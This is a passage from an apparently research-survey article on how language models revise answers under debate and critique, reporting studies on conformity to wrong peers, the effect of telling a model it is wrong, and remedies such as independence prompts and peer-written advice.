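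Much of the shortfall comes from voting, because two weak models can outvote a strong one without persuading it. Persuasion also did harm, since models across the teams changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to drop a right answer when no other model agreed with it. A strong generator is in that position when it can recall an obscure fact that its weak critics can't.

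Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found much better results on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either, and the models had to work out each character's type. The share of puzzles that individual models solved rose after debate from 35.3% to 77.1% for puzzles with four characters, and from 22.7% to 44.9% for puzzles with eight.

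Stronger models were clearly more likely to abandon a wrong answer that most of their team shared. When a model and most of its team started with the same wrong answer about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30.0%, but in one team the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. All the models kept a right answer more than 97% of the time when most of their team shared it.

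The puzzles suit debate because, unlike questions that rely on recalling a fact, they contain everything needed to test an argument. A model can check a claim about one character against the other statements in the puzzle.

### Being told only that an answer is wrong

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) tested the weakest possible critique, which is to tell a model that its answer is wrong without giving a reason. They used an 8B model that they had trained to predict the products of chemical reactions. The model had to write out the molecule rather than choose from a list. After each answer, the researchers told the model that it was wrong, even when it was right. At three stages of training, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones.

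The table gives both rates after the last stage of training. The final column applies the accuracy formula to a generator that starts at 80%.

| What the model did or read next | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered afresh, without seeing its old answer | 25.1% | 17.4% | 63.4% |
| A neutral request to review the answer | 3.6% | 1.8% | 77.5% |
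| A hint that there may be an issue | 11.7% | 3.9% | 71.4% |
| A statement that the answer is wrong | 32.3% | 6.4% | 55.4% |
| A statement that the answer is correct | 2.6% | 1.7% | 78.3% |

The last column is only an illustration, because the model's real starting accuracy was 41.6%, and a model that is right 80% of the time might stick to its right answers more often. The comparison with a fresh attempt doesn't depend on the 80% figure. Telling the model it was wrong worked worse than having it start again, because the model lost more right answers and fixed barely a third as many wrong ones.

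A real critic objects to only some answers, which does less damage. But at these rates, about 83% of its objections would have to be justified for revision to leave accuracy unchanged. In the earlier constructed example, only 43% of the critic's objections are justified when the generator is 80% accurate.

Training made the model more accurate but no better at keeping correct answers when told they were wrong. With this feedback, it lost 13% of its accuracy after the first stage of training and 22% after the last. The worked examples it was trained on seldom showed anyone reconsidering a step, which may explain why it could change an answer but rarely improve one.

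### Remedies that reduce revision

Most of the prompts that researchers have tried protect right answers but also block good corrections. When Qu and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the share of right answers lost when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer fell from 63.9% to 36.5%. The share of wrong answers corrected when peers unanimously gave the right answer also fell, from 52.7% to 32.5%. Asking the models to reflect on the conversation before giving a final answer lowered the two rates to 41.2% and 33.4%. The ratio of corrections to losses changed little. It was 0.82 without either prompt, 0.89 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.81 with reflection.

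*Conformity Mitigations* describes the same trade-off for six methods. The more a method helped models resist wrong peers, the less likely they were to learn from correct ones. Only one method, under a particular condition, improved on this trade-off.

Hao and colleagues tested a prompt that encouraged independence. They applied it to the fifth of answers that a statistical model rated most likely to change. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When they instead used the answer key to select correct answers at high risk of being changed, accuracy rose by 14.6 points. However, that group contained no wrong answers, so the prompt couldn't block any useful corrections, and real systems don't have the answer key. Wynn and colleagues told their models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly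 reduce the loss of correct answers and sometimes increased it.

Giving the model permission to disagree looks more effective. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this on 120 hard medical questions for which two peers gave the same wrong answer. The model adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time with no special instruction, 37% after a warning that peers may be mistaken, and 12% when the prompt presented the discussion as a critical review. On two other sets of medical questions, the critical-review prompt lowered this rate from 74% to 28% and from 72% to 37%. They don't report whether the prompt also made the model reject peers' correct answers, though the trade-off in the other studies suggests it would.

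### Remedies that change what the reviser reads

None of these studies tested hiding the number of critics who agree, but some results suggest what it would do. In Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' first test, one peer with an arbitrary wrong answer persuaded the model in none of 20 cases, while two who agreed persuaded it in 15 of 40. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five, and in many cases less. Merging two critiques that make the same point might therefore remove much of the pressure to conform, while hiding whether five or ten critics agreed might make little difference. But hiding the number would also hide real agreement among independent critics, which is useful evidence.

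Passing on approvals as well as objections may also help. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models faced seven peers, and the experiment varied how many dissented from the wrong answer. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time when no peer dissented, 4.3% when two did and 1.3% when three did. Models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted it 27.8% of the time with no dissenters and 25.2% with two, and gave it up only as the dissenters approached a majority. A reviser that sees only objections loses this protection, although an approval can just as easily protect a wrong answer.

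None of these experiments directly tested filtering critiques before the reviser sees them, either. The closest is a check that Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues ran after the discussion. They asked the model the question again without the peers' messages, and flagged its answer from the discussion if it matched the peers' answer but differed from the new one. On medical exam questions, 68% of the flags were correct. A correct flag shows that peers changed the answer, but not whether the change improved it, so choosing between the two answers requires another method.

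The most promising result comes from changing how the critics write. In an ordinary debate, each model reads the others' answers but doesn't have to respond to any particular one. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) had each of four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B write advice to every other copy about that copy's own answer. The advice could defend a sound argument as well as attack a weak one. It made revision more selective, which the prompts had failed to do. On AIME problems, the ratio of the beneficial revision rate to the harmful one rose from 0.85 to 1.96, and individual accuracy rose from 29.8% to 35.4%.

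On a sample of 200 TruthfulQA questions, the gain was much smaller, from 77.9% to 79.3%. Having a model critique its own answer three times, which took the same number of extra model calls, gave 75.2%, so advice from another copy was better than self-criticism there. All the advisers were as strong as the models they advised. A weak critic might write advice that is equally specific but wrong.

Qu and colleagues recommend that a model look for evidence for and against each peer's answer before it revises, but they did not test this. It should work best when there is a document or calculation to check. On a closed-book question, asking a critic for evidence may only produce a more detailed false argument, which Hao and colleagues found to be the most persuasive kind.

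### Whether stronger generators resist better

Larger models seem to resist wrong feedback better. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the smallest models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 27.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 7.1% for the largest. But Qu and colleagues' models, all in the middle size group, abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one. Differences in prompts, questions and models evidently matter as much as size, so we can't predict how a strong generator would behave just by scaling down Qu and colleagues' numbers for small models.

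Newer models are not always steadier either. On questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it simply reconsidered them, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. In a larger test, Hao and colleagues put GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus under the same pressure from a wrong majority in 14,055 cases. Qwen3-Plus was only 2.1 percentage points less likely than GPT-4o to give up a right answer.

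In the most recent test, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity* (October 2026), every frontier model conformed to some degree. The models hardly ever adopted an answer far from their own, but readily adopted one close to what they might have written. Weak critics' mistakes are often plausible in this way, because models tend to share wrong answers. A strong generator may therefore reject a weak critic's absurd objections but still accept a common misconception when several critics repeat it. None of these experiments tested whether written critiques from weaker models lead a strong 2026 model to change a fact it has recalled.
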